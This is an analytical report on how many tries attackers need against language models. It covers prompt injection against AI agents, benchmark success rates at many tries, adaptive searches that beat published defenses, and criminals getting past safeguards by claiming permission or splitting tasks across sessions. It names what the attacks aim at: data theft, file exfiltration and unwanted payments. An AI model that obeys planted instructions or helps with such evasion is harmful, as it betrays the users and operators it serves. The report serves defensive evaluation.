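The theorem concerns an attacker who wants to learn a hidden fact, whereas a jailbreaker wants to find an input that works. Kaneko and Baldwin use the same symbol for both goals. In the theorem, it stands for a property of the system that is fixed in advance and influences every response. In the jailbreak experiments, it stands for whether an attempt succeeded, which they determine from the response itself. A response cannot carry more than h(p) bits about its own success, where h(p) is the binary entropy of the success rate p, and this limit is tiny when attacks rarely succeed. The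 measured bits may therefore partly reflect the success rate, which makes the slope of −1 harder to interpret, although the reduction in queries is clear either way.

Someone can also find a working input without learning anything along the way. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that every try fails drops to 1% after about 460 tries. In general, the number of tries needed is

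k = log(1/error) / log(1/(1 − p))

where "error" is now the chance of never succeeding. The number again grows with the logarithm of 1/error, but here the attacker uses the responses only to know when to stop. Hiding all other feedback can therefore reduce an adaptive attacker to a static one, but it cannot make the attack harder than that.

Głuch and Urbanke connect the two problems in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020). They ask how many queries an attacker needs to find adversarial examples for a classifier at least half as well as someone who knows the classifier completely. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows how the owner trained the classifier, but doesn't know the training examples and can ask only yes-or-no questions.

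The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how closely the attack must fit the particular classifier. Suppose any single attack plan works against at most a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced. The attacker then needs at least about log2(1/s) queries to identify a plan that works. The minimum is about 20 queries if no plan works against more than one classifier in a million, and zero if one plan works against nearly all of them. An attacker who has found a universal jailbreak on a similar model may be close to this second case, and hiding the target's responses would then achieve little.

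Głuch and Urbanke argue that classifiers are safer when their decisions depend on many unpredictable details of the training data. They proved this for two artificial tasks. The number of queries an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of training examples when the classifier copies the label of the nearest example. For a simple type of neural network, the number grows with the number of measurements that describe each input. Głuch and Urbanke suspect that neural networks in general may be much less secure than the nearest-example method. Their proofs explain why limiting bits per query slows an attacker who must adapt to a particular system, but not one whose method works on most systems. The proofs do not show how many queries a chatbot could withstand.

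### Hiding probabilities and reasoning

Providers can withhold both the token probabilities and the raw reasoning that Kaneko and Baldwin tested, and some had begun to do so before their paper appeared. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024 and showed a summary instead. Anthropic displayed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, but started summarizing long passages of reasoning with Claude 4 that May. In 2025 OpenAI still let developers request token probabilities from some models, while Anthropic did not offer them. Kaneko and Baldwin did not test summaries, so their results cannot show how much of the protection from hiding reasoning a summary provides. Hiding outputs does little to protect a model such as DeepSeek-R1, because anyone can download it and see everything it produces.

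Honest developers use the same outputs. Token probabilities, like an image classifier's scores, help them decide which answers a person should check. A developer whose application keeps giving wrong answers can read the model's reasoning to find the step where it misinterpreted an instruction, but a summary of that reasoning may leave the step out.

Withholding token probabilities can hinder auditors even more than attackers. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model gives a dangerous one-word answer to a question, and the true rate is 0.1%. If the service shows token probabilities, the auditor can read the rate from a single response. Otherwise the auditor has to ask repeatedly and count. A thousand queries have a 37% chance of never producing the answer, and estimating the rate to within about 10% of its true value takes around 100,000. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, withholding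 probabilities made attacks about ten times as long. Here it makes the audit 100,000 times as long, because the auditor needs an accurate rate rather than a single success.

A provider can reduce this drawback by giving fuller outputs to people it has vetted. Anthropic did something similar with Claude 4 by letting developers apply for access to the full reasoning. But an attacker may try to pass as an approved developer, and independent researchers without approval still have to work from the public responses.

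## AI agents under repeated prompt injection

An attacker who plants instructions for an AI agent can try many times, but may never see a response because the agent answers its user. Anyone who can publish a page, send a message or share a document can put instructions in front of an agent that reads web pages, email or files. The attacker needs no account with the company that runs the model, so account bans and rate limits do little, and the victim pays for the queries.

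### What an outsider can try and see

The attacker gets clear feedback when an attack works, because stolen data or money arrives. A failed attack usually produces only silence, which could mean that the agent ignored the instructions, that a safeguard removed them, or that the agent hasn't opened the message yet. In Bleichenbacher's attack on encryption, by contrast, the attacker got a yes or no to every query.

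To learn more, an attacker can buy access to the same agent and practice on their own inbox, much as spammers used test mailboxes. But practice doesn't reveal everything about the victim. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the report on tests and risks published with the model, Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are attacking.

One planted text, such as a web page, can also give an attacker many tries, since it can compromise any agent that reads it. If the attacker wants one particular person's files, the chance of success is the attack success rate at k, where k is the number of planted texts that person's agent will read. An attacker who would accept any victim can put one text in front of thousands of agents, so the success rate at one try matters most.

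The technology news site VentureBeat reports that in early 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on it. Cowork is an agent that works with a user's files, and instructions hidden in a document made it send out confidential ones. The attack worked on two models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable.

### Published rates by number of tries

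Much of the public data on repeated attacks comes from the security company Gray Swan. In November 2025 it tested Opus 4.5 with strong attacks collected from a public competition. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time within one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Other models did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

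Anthropic also runs its own tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan built. Shade gets up to 200 tries at each scenario, a task with a particular harmful goal. In its February 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6's results differed greatly between writing code and operating a computer through its graphical interface.

Gray Swan built its newer benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers. It covers only instructions planted in material that an agent reads, and reports results for up to 15 tries.

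| Test | Model | One try | More tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 2025 attacks | Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Shade, graphical interface | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
| The same, with added safeguards | Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 57.1% at 200 |
| Shade, coding | Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% at 200 |
| Gray Swan, early 2026 attacks | Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 |
| The same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 |

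Only rows from the same test can be compared. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 63% for Opus 4.5 come from tests with different attacks, scenarios and numbers of tries, so they don't show that Opus 5 is 30 times safer. Even the comparison between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is flawed, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the other models ran on their public services, which may have had some.

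The Decoder's 63% figure for Opus 4.5 probably includes attacks other than prompt injection. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 has two charts, one for planted instructions and one that adds jailbreaks and attacks made directly by a user. The Opus 4.6 card later put Opus 4.5 at only 16.5% after 100 tries with planted instructions. Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected some grading errors in the meantime, but the likeliest explanation for most of the gap is that The Decoder quoted the combined chart.

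Different benchmarks can rank the same models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, planted instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 tries had a success rate of 20.0% against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

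### Why a hundred tries achieve less than expected

If attempts against Opus 4.5 were independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per try. At 4.7% per try, this formula predicts a 38% success rate at ten tries and 99% at 100. The reported rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the formula is close at ten tries but far too high at 100.

Other tests show the same pattern. The table below adds results from the Opus 5 system card, which often gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success.

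| Test | Average per try | Tries | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |
| Opus 5, web browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% (11 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5, web browser | 29.7% | 10 | 97% | 55% (71 of 129) |

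The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, found a similar gap in January 2025. It attacked an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and repeated each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The formula would have predicted success on nearly every target.

The formula overstates the risk because the scenarios differ in difficulty, as the graphical-interface row shows most clearly. Its 0.54% success rate over 2,800 attempts means about 15 successes, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded on about 7.5% of attempts.

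If each target has its own chance p of being compromised on any one try, the share of targets not yet compromised after k tries is the average of (1 − p)^k over all targets. Easy targets are compromised early, so those that remain are mostly hard, and each further try achieves less than the one before. Two groups of targets are enough to reproduce the results for Opus 4.5. If each try has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%, the average success rate is 4.7% after one try, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly as reported.

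Other mixtures would fit too, and some are worse for the operator. If attacks on the hard 37% of targets succeeded once in 10,000 tries on average instead of never, the three rates would barely change, and a test of 100 tries per target would probably not reveal the difference. But an attacker with 10,000 tries would succeed on 86% of targets instead of 63%. An operator who sees the success rate level off at 63% therefore can't conclude that the remaining targets are secure.

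### Estimating risk at a thousand tries

Testers rarely make thousands of tries on every target, because each one costs money. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to predict the success rate at a large number of tries from a small test. They developed it for jailbreaks, but the arithmetic is the same for agents. It has three steps:

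1. Make n attempts on each target and count the successes.
2. Use the counts to estimate how the chance of success varies between targets. The method assumes that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β.
3. Extend the result to N attempts.

The best version of the third step uses this formula, where ASR@n means the attack success rate at n:

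ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

The parameter α is small when attacks on many targets have a chance of success close to zero, and the success rate then rises slowly with more tries. Suppose a test finds a 63% success rate at 100 tries. If α is 1, ten times as many tries cut the share of surviving targets from 37% to 3.7%, which raises the success rate to 96%. If α is 0.25, the success rate is only 79% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 10,000. Halving the number of surviving targets takes twice as many tries when α is 1 and 16 times as many when α is 0.25.

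Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per target to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points. With either of the two reported errors, their prediction is accurate enough to replace a test that uses ten times as many attempts.

Even so, the method's assumptions may not hold for an agent. It assumes that the attack's chance of success against each target stays the same from one try to the next, which is wrong for an attacker who learns from failures. It also assumes that the attack will eventually succeed against every target, because a beta distribution gives no target a chance of exactly zero. If some targets really are immune, perhaps because the agent lacks a tool that the attack requires, the method will overestimate success at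 very large N. The fitted values also apply only to one combination of attack, model and grader.

Feng and colleagues also found that an attack that does better than another on one try can do worse over many. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack called ADV-LLM initially outperformed one that made simple random changes to the text, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 tries. This could happen if repeating an attack helped in one case but not the other. For example, an attack that always works on 10% of targets and never on the rest would stay at 10% however often the attacker repeated it. An attack that works 2% of the time on every target would start at 2% but reach 11% at six tries and 26% at 15.

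The ranking of two models can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. With extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length first) switched off, Shade's first try in a graphical interface succeeded 19.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35.4% of the time against Opus 4.5. After 200 tries, the success rate was 92.9% against Sonnet and 85.7% against Opus. If Anthropic used 14 scenarios, as it did in later tests, that gap is a single scenario, which is weak evidence that Sonnet is worse. Still, a buyer who saw only the first-try rates would think Sonnet much safer.

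*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) distinguishes two regimes. In the slow regime, the chance that k tries all fail shrinks roughly as a power of k, as in the formula of Feng and colleagues. In the fast regime, it also shrinks exponentially with k.

### Attacks from public competitions

Gray Swan gets its attacks from competitions in which people try to make AI agents misbehave. In the competition behind the 2025 benchmark, thousands of skilled participants kept refining their attacks on leading models. Gray Swan then selected attacks that worked on several models and ran them against new models. The 2026 benchmark draws on later competitions and began with 28 scenarios and 1,130 selected attacks. The attackers' goals include stealing private data, destroying data and making payments the user did not want.

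This selection makes the benchmark harder than everyday use, since few attackers on the open web have a collection of the best attacks from thousands of people. But the benchmark is still static, because each try uses a different attack from the same collection. An adaptive attacker could do better, and retests of published defenses suggest that the difference can be large.

Competition participants also tailor their attacks to the models they target, so those models tend to do worse on the benchmark than models that nobody attacked. Anthropic therefore excluded models that had been competition targets from its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1. Excluding them allowed it to report on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

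The change also raised the scores of models that had already been tested. Opus 5's success rate at 15 tries rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which uses a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks, reports a rate of 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 20.0%. Opus 5 ran with somewhat different safeguards in the two tests, but the new attacks probably account for most of both increases. Scores from July and September are therefore hard to compare, even when the benchmark has the same name.

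On the larger set, attacks against Fable 5.1 had a success rate of 0.1% at one try and 1.0% at 15 tries, while those against GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 8.5% at 15. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was 9.2%, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded on 0.21% of tries against Astra, down from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Fable figures are for the previous version of the model, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

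### How long a zero lasts

In November 2025, Shade failed against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in every graphical-interface scenario, even with 200 tries at each. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, which by February 2026 succeeded against the same model on 28.0% of first tries and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 tries. Because the model was the same, the earlier result showed only that the earlier version of Shade had not found a successful attack.

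The 0% attack success rate for Opus 4.6 in coding should be read with the same caution. VentureBeat attributed both this result and the 78.6% success rate in a graphical interface to the same attack. But the two tests used different scenarios, and only the graphical-interface test included the stronger attacker, so the gap between the rates doesn't measure how much safer coding is. In July, a later version of the coding attacker succeeded against Opus 5, a newer model, in 13 of 40 scenarios.

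In September Gray Swan introduced a coding attacker trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios and on 91% of tries. Anthropic considers this test far more favorable to attackers than real life, because the attacker practiced on the same 40 scenarios. A real attacker would have to learn the details of someone else's setup, probably without seeing any responses. Still, the success rate per try rose from under 1% to over 90% within two months, with the same scenarios and nominally the same model. Some of that rise may come from changes to Anthropic's classifiers, which by September could pass a request to an older model, but Anthropic confirms that attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

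Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, thinks prompt injection cannot be prevented in general but sees real progress in blocking specific cases. A reader replied that today's models may always be prone to confusing trusted and untrusted text because they process everything as one stream, but that other designs might avoid this. The results so far fit Schneier's view of current models, since each generation resists the attacks its developers can test, but then someone finds better ones.

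### Safeguards that stop most tries

Anthropic also runs probes that inspect material before the agent acts on it and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. The probes cut the strongest coding attacker's success rate per try against Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario were equally hard, the probes would have raised the average number of tries needed from about 1.1 to 5.5. That increase matters a great deal if an attacker can place only one or two messages, but hardly at all if the attacker can place 200.

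The probes would be more effective if the operator blocked a sender after the first flag and the sender couldn't return under another name. The probes stop about 73 of every 100 tries, and 18 of the rest succeed, so an attacker would succeed before the first flag only about one time in five, however many tries they planned. Blocking a sender is easy for email, but text planted on a busy website may come from anyone who can post a comment there.

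Blocking on the first flag would also make false positives do more harm to honest people. A customer whose message resembles an instruction to the agent might have all their later mail to the company blocked. Anthropic faced a milder version of this choice in February 2026, when it replaced its browser safeguards with new ones that raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use but let slightly more attacks through. With Opus 4.6, the number of scenarios in which at least one of ten attacks succeeded rose from one to three out of 389. Most users would probably accept that trade-off, because an agent that keeps stopping for harmless web pages is of little use.

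A stronger arrangement, which Anthropic calls auto mode, combines the probes with a classifier that checks the agent's actions before they take effect, so an attacker has to get past both. In July, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on, while attacks succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios without safeguards. Attackers had only ten tries per scenario. In a similar test in September, according to Anthropic, the attacks came from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7, so the attackers had not learned to evade the newer system.

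The alternative is to ask users to monitor the agent themselves. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat that this is unfair to people who aren't programmers. They would have to spot a suspicious action among many ordinary ones, and an agent that needs constant supervision saves them little work.

### What to ask about a quoted rate

A seller who quotes a success rate of 0.5% could mean that attackers succeed on 0.5% of tries or in 0.5% of scenarios. In the same test of Opus 5 in a graphical interface, attackers succeeded on 0.54% of tries and in 7% of scenarios. A buyer should ask for both figures, and for the rate at several values of k. Relative improvements are less useful, because a halved rate could mean a drop from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. VentureBeat notes that Google's model card for Gemini 3 reported better resistance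 than earlier models without giving absolute rates.

The buyer should also ask for results from the kind of work the agent will do. Fable 5.1's overall attack success rate at 15 tries was 1.0%, but the rate was 4.1% in graphical interfaces, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tasks that use other software tools. A company that wants an agent to operate its accounting program through a graphical interface should plan for the 4.1% rate. It should also ask what the successful attacks achieved, because a leaked calendar entry and an unauthorized payment each count as one success.

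Attack success depends on which safeguards were on and which model answered. When certain safety classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. In the September browser test without prompt-injection safeguards, this happened in about 16% of attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. In the test with the strongest coding attacker, all the successful attacks came from requests that the older model answered, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the diverted attacks, because the classifiers may have diverted the most dangerous ones.

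A small test can't show that an agent is perfectly safe. If attacks fail in all 129 test scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes that the test scenarios resemble the buyer's own. VentureBeat recommends commissioning independent tests before using an agent for real work. The testers should know how the buyer has configured the agent and be free to adapt their attacks, since a fixed set tests the model only against attacks that others have already found.

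Finally, the buyer has to estimate how many hostile texts its agents will read. Suppose 500 employees each have an agent that reads their email, and an attacker sends all of them the same message. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, the message will compromise one agent on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of compromising at least one agent would be 63%. But 500 agents with the same model, instructions and tools are almost the same target, so most messages will probably compromise none of them, and an occasional message will compromise many at once. The buyer can reduce that risk by limiting what each agent may do without approval, which slows employees down somewhat but works even against attacks that no benchmark contains.

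## Published defenses retested by adaptive attackers

Testers who adapt their attacks often get very different results from testers who use a fixed set. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to retest twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defenses reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

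### Twelve defenses

| Type of defense | How it works | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions remind the model what to obey | 3 | 95–99% |
| Training | The model practices on examples of attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Filtering | A separate classifier looks for attacks | 4 | 71–94% |
| Hidden checks | A secret test shows whether planted text has changed the model's behavior | 2 | 95% for one; for the other, over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |

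The tests used different models and tasks, so small gaps between the rows mean little.

The researchers used an automated search to attack eight of the defenses, all tested on AI agents. A language model proposed a text to plant, software tried it on the defended agent and scored the result, and the model used the score to propose a better text. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defense and the model behind the agent. Under a cap of 100 queries a day, even 110 queries would have taken only two days. The researchers attacked the other four defenses with a model they trained by rewarding attempts that came closer to success.

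More than 500 people also joined an online contest to attack the agents, with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that people and the search both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares the combined results of many people with a single run of the search. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

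Both kinds of attacker got more feedback than an outsider usually would. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and the search received the confidence score of any filter it faced. However, only one of the four filters is proprietary, so a real attacker could practice on a private copy of the other three. Keeping a defense's design secret helped only a little. The search beat MELON, one of the hidden checks, in 76% of scenarios without information about how it worked and in 95% with that information.

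Some filters also made the agents much less useful. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without any defense, but only 39% with PIGuard, the filter that resisted attacks best. With another filter, PromptGuard, it still completed 72%, but the search succeeded 94% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues did not test one family of defenses, in which an agent fixes its plan before reading any outside material. Most of their attacks could not have worked against such an agent, because planted text arrives too late to change the plan. However, such an agent cannot do the many tasks whose steps depend on what it reads along the way. Because the study left out these defenses, it is evidence against relying on a model to recognize an attack, but not against restricting what an agent can do.

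### Why a fixed list overstates safety

In the study's clearest example, an agent running GPT-5 Mini had no added defense. A standard attack text from a public benchmark never succeeded against it, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A company that tested its filter on this agent with the standard text would have measured a perfect score whether the filter was on or off.

Testing a defense against a fixed list measures how many known attacks still work, but an attacker needs only one that works and can look for it outside the list. A filter that blocked only the exact texts on the list would have a 0% attack success rate in the test and protect nobody. Training a model on known attacks is less crude but can fail in the same way. Only 2% of the standard attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, but an adaptive search found a successful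 attack in 96% of scenarios. Lists also go out of date, because they contain attacks that worked on earlier models.

Published defenses for image classifiers had already failed against adaptive attackers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner bypassed seven of nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Many of the defenses stopped only the standard attack method, so other methods still worked.

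The success rate of an adaptive attack is only a minimum, as Shade's early zeros against Opus 4.5 showed, so a stronger attacker might beat PIGuard in more than 71% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses offer no improvement, but with GPT-5 Mini, a prompting defense, Spotlighting, cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. The search ran on 80 combinations of user task and attack, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though an attacker with a bigger budget might have eliminated it.

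### Whether persistence pays

The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on how much an attacker gains by continuing after a refusal. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built 21 scenarios in which an AI agent does an office task, such as reviewing a supplier, and an attacker controls part of what it reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered every earlier attempt and response, while the defender started afresh each time.

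In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By the fifteenth, the rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini. Of the 108 contests attackers won, they won 3 in the first round, 35 by the third and 85 by the tenth, and the total was still rising when the contests ended.

The formula for independent tries predicted more successes than testers observed on the static prompt injection benchmarks, but here it predicts fewer. Three first-round successes in 945 contests imply a success rate of 4.7% after 15 independent tries, while the observed rate was 11.4%. Three successes are too few for a reliable estimate, but a separate experiment on three of the scenarios provides better evidence. With 15 tries per contest, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers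 who could not see them won none of 36.

Memory also helped the defender. In another experiment, attackers won 57% of contests against a defender with no record of earlier attempts and 31% against one that kept the conversation history. Keeping the history works like a simple form of stateful detection, which an attacker can evade by opening a new session.

In the other study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tried to jailbreak Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. An open model without safety training wrote the adaptive attacks, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the answer was harmful. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

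| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search, up to three steps | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting (some requests only) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| One persuasive version, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Franco credits "adaptive/persuasion" attacks with 94% of the successes against Opus 4.8 and 97% of those against Fable 5. But the persuasion attack makes a single attempt and uses no feedback. The two adaptive attacks account for 76% and 92% of the successes, respectively. Against Fable 5.1, the adaptive search did only slightly better than the single attempt, though Franco used a newer attacking model for that round, which may have raised both figures.

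A little over half of the branching search's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, and by the third step few new ones were appearing. Franco concludes that an attacker gains little from further iterations.

| | Jain and colleagues | Franco |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of targets | Scenarios adjusted so that attacks could succeed over several rounds | A broad list of harmful requests |
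| Attacker | Commercial models, which may refuse to attack | A model without safety training, running established jailbreak methods |
| What counts as success | One specific forbidden output | Any answer the judges consider harmful |
| Limit | 15 rounds | 3 steps for the search, 12 for rewriting |

Each of these differences would make successes come later in the first study. Jain and colleagues revised scenarios that were too easy or too hard, so the design partly explains the near-zero result in the first round. Their attackers also had to produce one exact result, such as a passing score for a particular supplier, and could use a failed attempt to see how close they came. Franco's attackers started with methods that other researchers had already refined, and could succeed with any of many harmful answers.

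Each "step" in Franco's study could also use several queries. The rewriting attack ran in eight parallel streams, so two steps could use up to 16 queries, about as many as an entire contest in Jain and colleagues' study. The branching search tried several versions at each step. Measured in queries, the two results are much closer than they first appear. Both are consistent with an attacker gaining a good deal from the first dozen or so queries. Only Jain and colleagues found gains continuing to the end of the test, but Franco's search stopped too soon to rule out later gains.

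The difference matters to an operator considering whether to close sessions after a few refusals. Stopping every contest after three rounds would have prevented two-thirds of the successes that Jain and colleagues recorded, but far fewer of Franco's. The rule would also cut off honest users who need several tries to explain what they want.

Fable 5 left 44% of the prompts in the search and persuasion tests unanswered, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the prompts that each model answered, the branching search had similar success rates against both (9.7% and 10.1%). Fable 5's advantage against that attack therefore came mainly from answering less often.

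### Counting computation instead of queries

Since a step can hide many queries, and a query can hide a great deal of work, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure an attack by the computation it uses. Their unit is the floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. When a language model processes text, it uses roughly

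operations = 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A model with 7 billion parameters that writes 250 tokens therefore uses about 3.5 trillion operations. The researchers add up the operations used by the target, any model that helps write the attack, and a judge that decides whether the attack succeeded. They ask how many operations an attacker uses, on average, before half of all requests have succeeded. The table gives the results for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations.

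| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Success within ten queries, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the model's internals | 20 | 400 | 73% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 16 | 39 | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8 | 23 | 94% |

Query counts are a poor way to compare the effort these attacks take, because the first attack tests 128 candidate texts on the attacker's own copy of the model for each try counted. Against the larger model, that attack took 20 times as much effort, while the templates took less than three times as much. A sensible attacker would use the templates, so the smaller increase better measures how much security the larger model adds.

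The exact totals are doubtful. According to the paper, the judge has 8 billion parameters and processes about 2,000 tokens per attempt. By the formula, the judge alone would use 32 trillion operations per attempt, more than several of the totals in the table. The ranking of the attacks is probably more reliable than the ratios between them.

Computation is also a small part of what an attack costs. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card to run their most compute-intensive attack on 200 requests, or at most three minutes per request. If the card costs $1 an hour, that is at most five cents. If the attacker also makes 100 queries at one cent each, loses ten $5 accounts, and works two hours at $50 an hour, the total is about $151.

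| Expense | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computation | $0.05 |
| Queries | $1 |
| Replacement accounts | $50 |
| Skilled work | $100 |

Doubling the computation would add five cents to a total of about $151. Doubling the price of an account would add $50, and a program that did the skilled work would save $100. Ehghaghi and colleagues leave out bans and skill, the two largest expenses in this example. They also tested only small open models, allowed at most ten queries, and did not adapt the attacks to any defense.

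Their measure is most useful for work that a provider never sees. In one experiment, attack texts developed on a model with half a billion parameters worked on 15% of requests to a model with 8 billion within ten queries, and the rate had leveled off by then.

An attacker can also reduce the average effort per success by reusing attacks that worked. In contests run by Jain and colleagues, each success took about 122 rounds and an hour of running time. When replayed, the successful sequences worked again on the same model 67% of the time but on other models only 12% of the time.

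### What criminals have been seen to do

Researchers who spend hundreds of queries looking for a weakness may not resemble real attackers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues raised this objection in "*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*" (2023). A gradient shows which small changes to an input would shift a model's output most, and calculating it normally requires access to the model's internals. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), their collaboration between industry and academia could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion detection systems, where the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly, without queries.

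The objection to gradient-based attacks applies to only a small part of the evidence from Nasr and colleagues, who used gradients against one of the twelve defenses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection by assuming an attacker who searches without gradients, trying random changes and keeping the best one. But the objection is about what attackers actually do, and this reply doesn't establish that they search this way in practice.

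The best recent evidence on that comes from an analysis of criminals' prompt logs that Cisco Talos, a security research group, published in August 2026. The logs came from computers running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the criminals had exposed them online by accident. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate evasion. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* quotes Talos as writing that "most of the time it was a simple 'I'm allowed to do this,'" after which the model complied.

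Some criminals also split a job into pieces that looked harmless. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that this worked across models and platforms. A safeguard that looks at only one request or one session at a time would miss such a job.

These habits show how little effort the criminals needed, but not how much more they would have been willing to make. Someone who gets help by claiming permission has no reason to run a search. The logs probably also overrepresent careless criminals, since careful ones are less likely to leave their records exposed. Most of the logs concern computer security, where a claim of permission is often true because companies hire people to attack their own systems. A model that refused everyone who claimed permission would be useless for this work. Convective, which sells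 AI services, recommends checking authorization outside the model, so that a customer's word is not enough.

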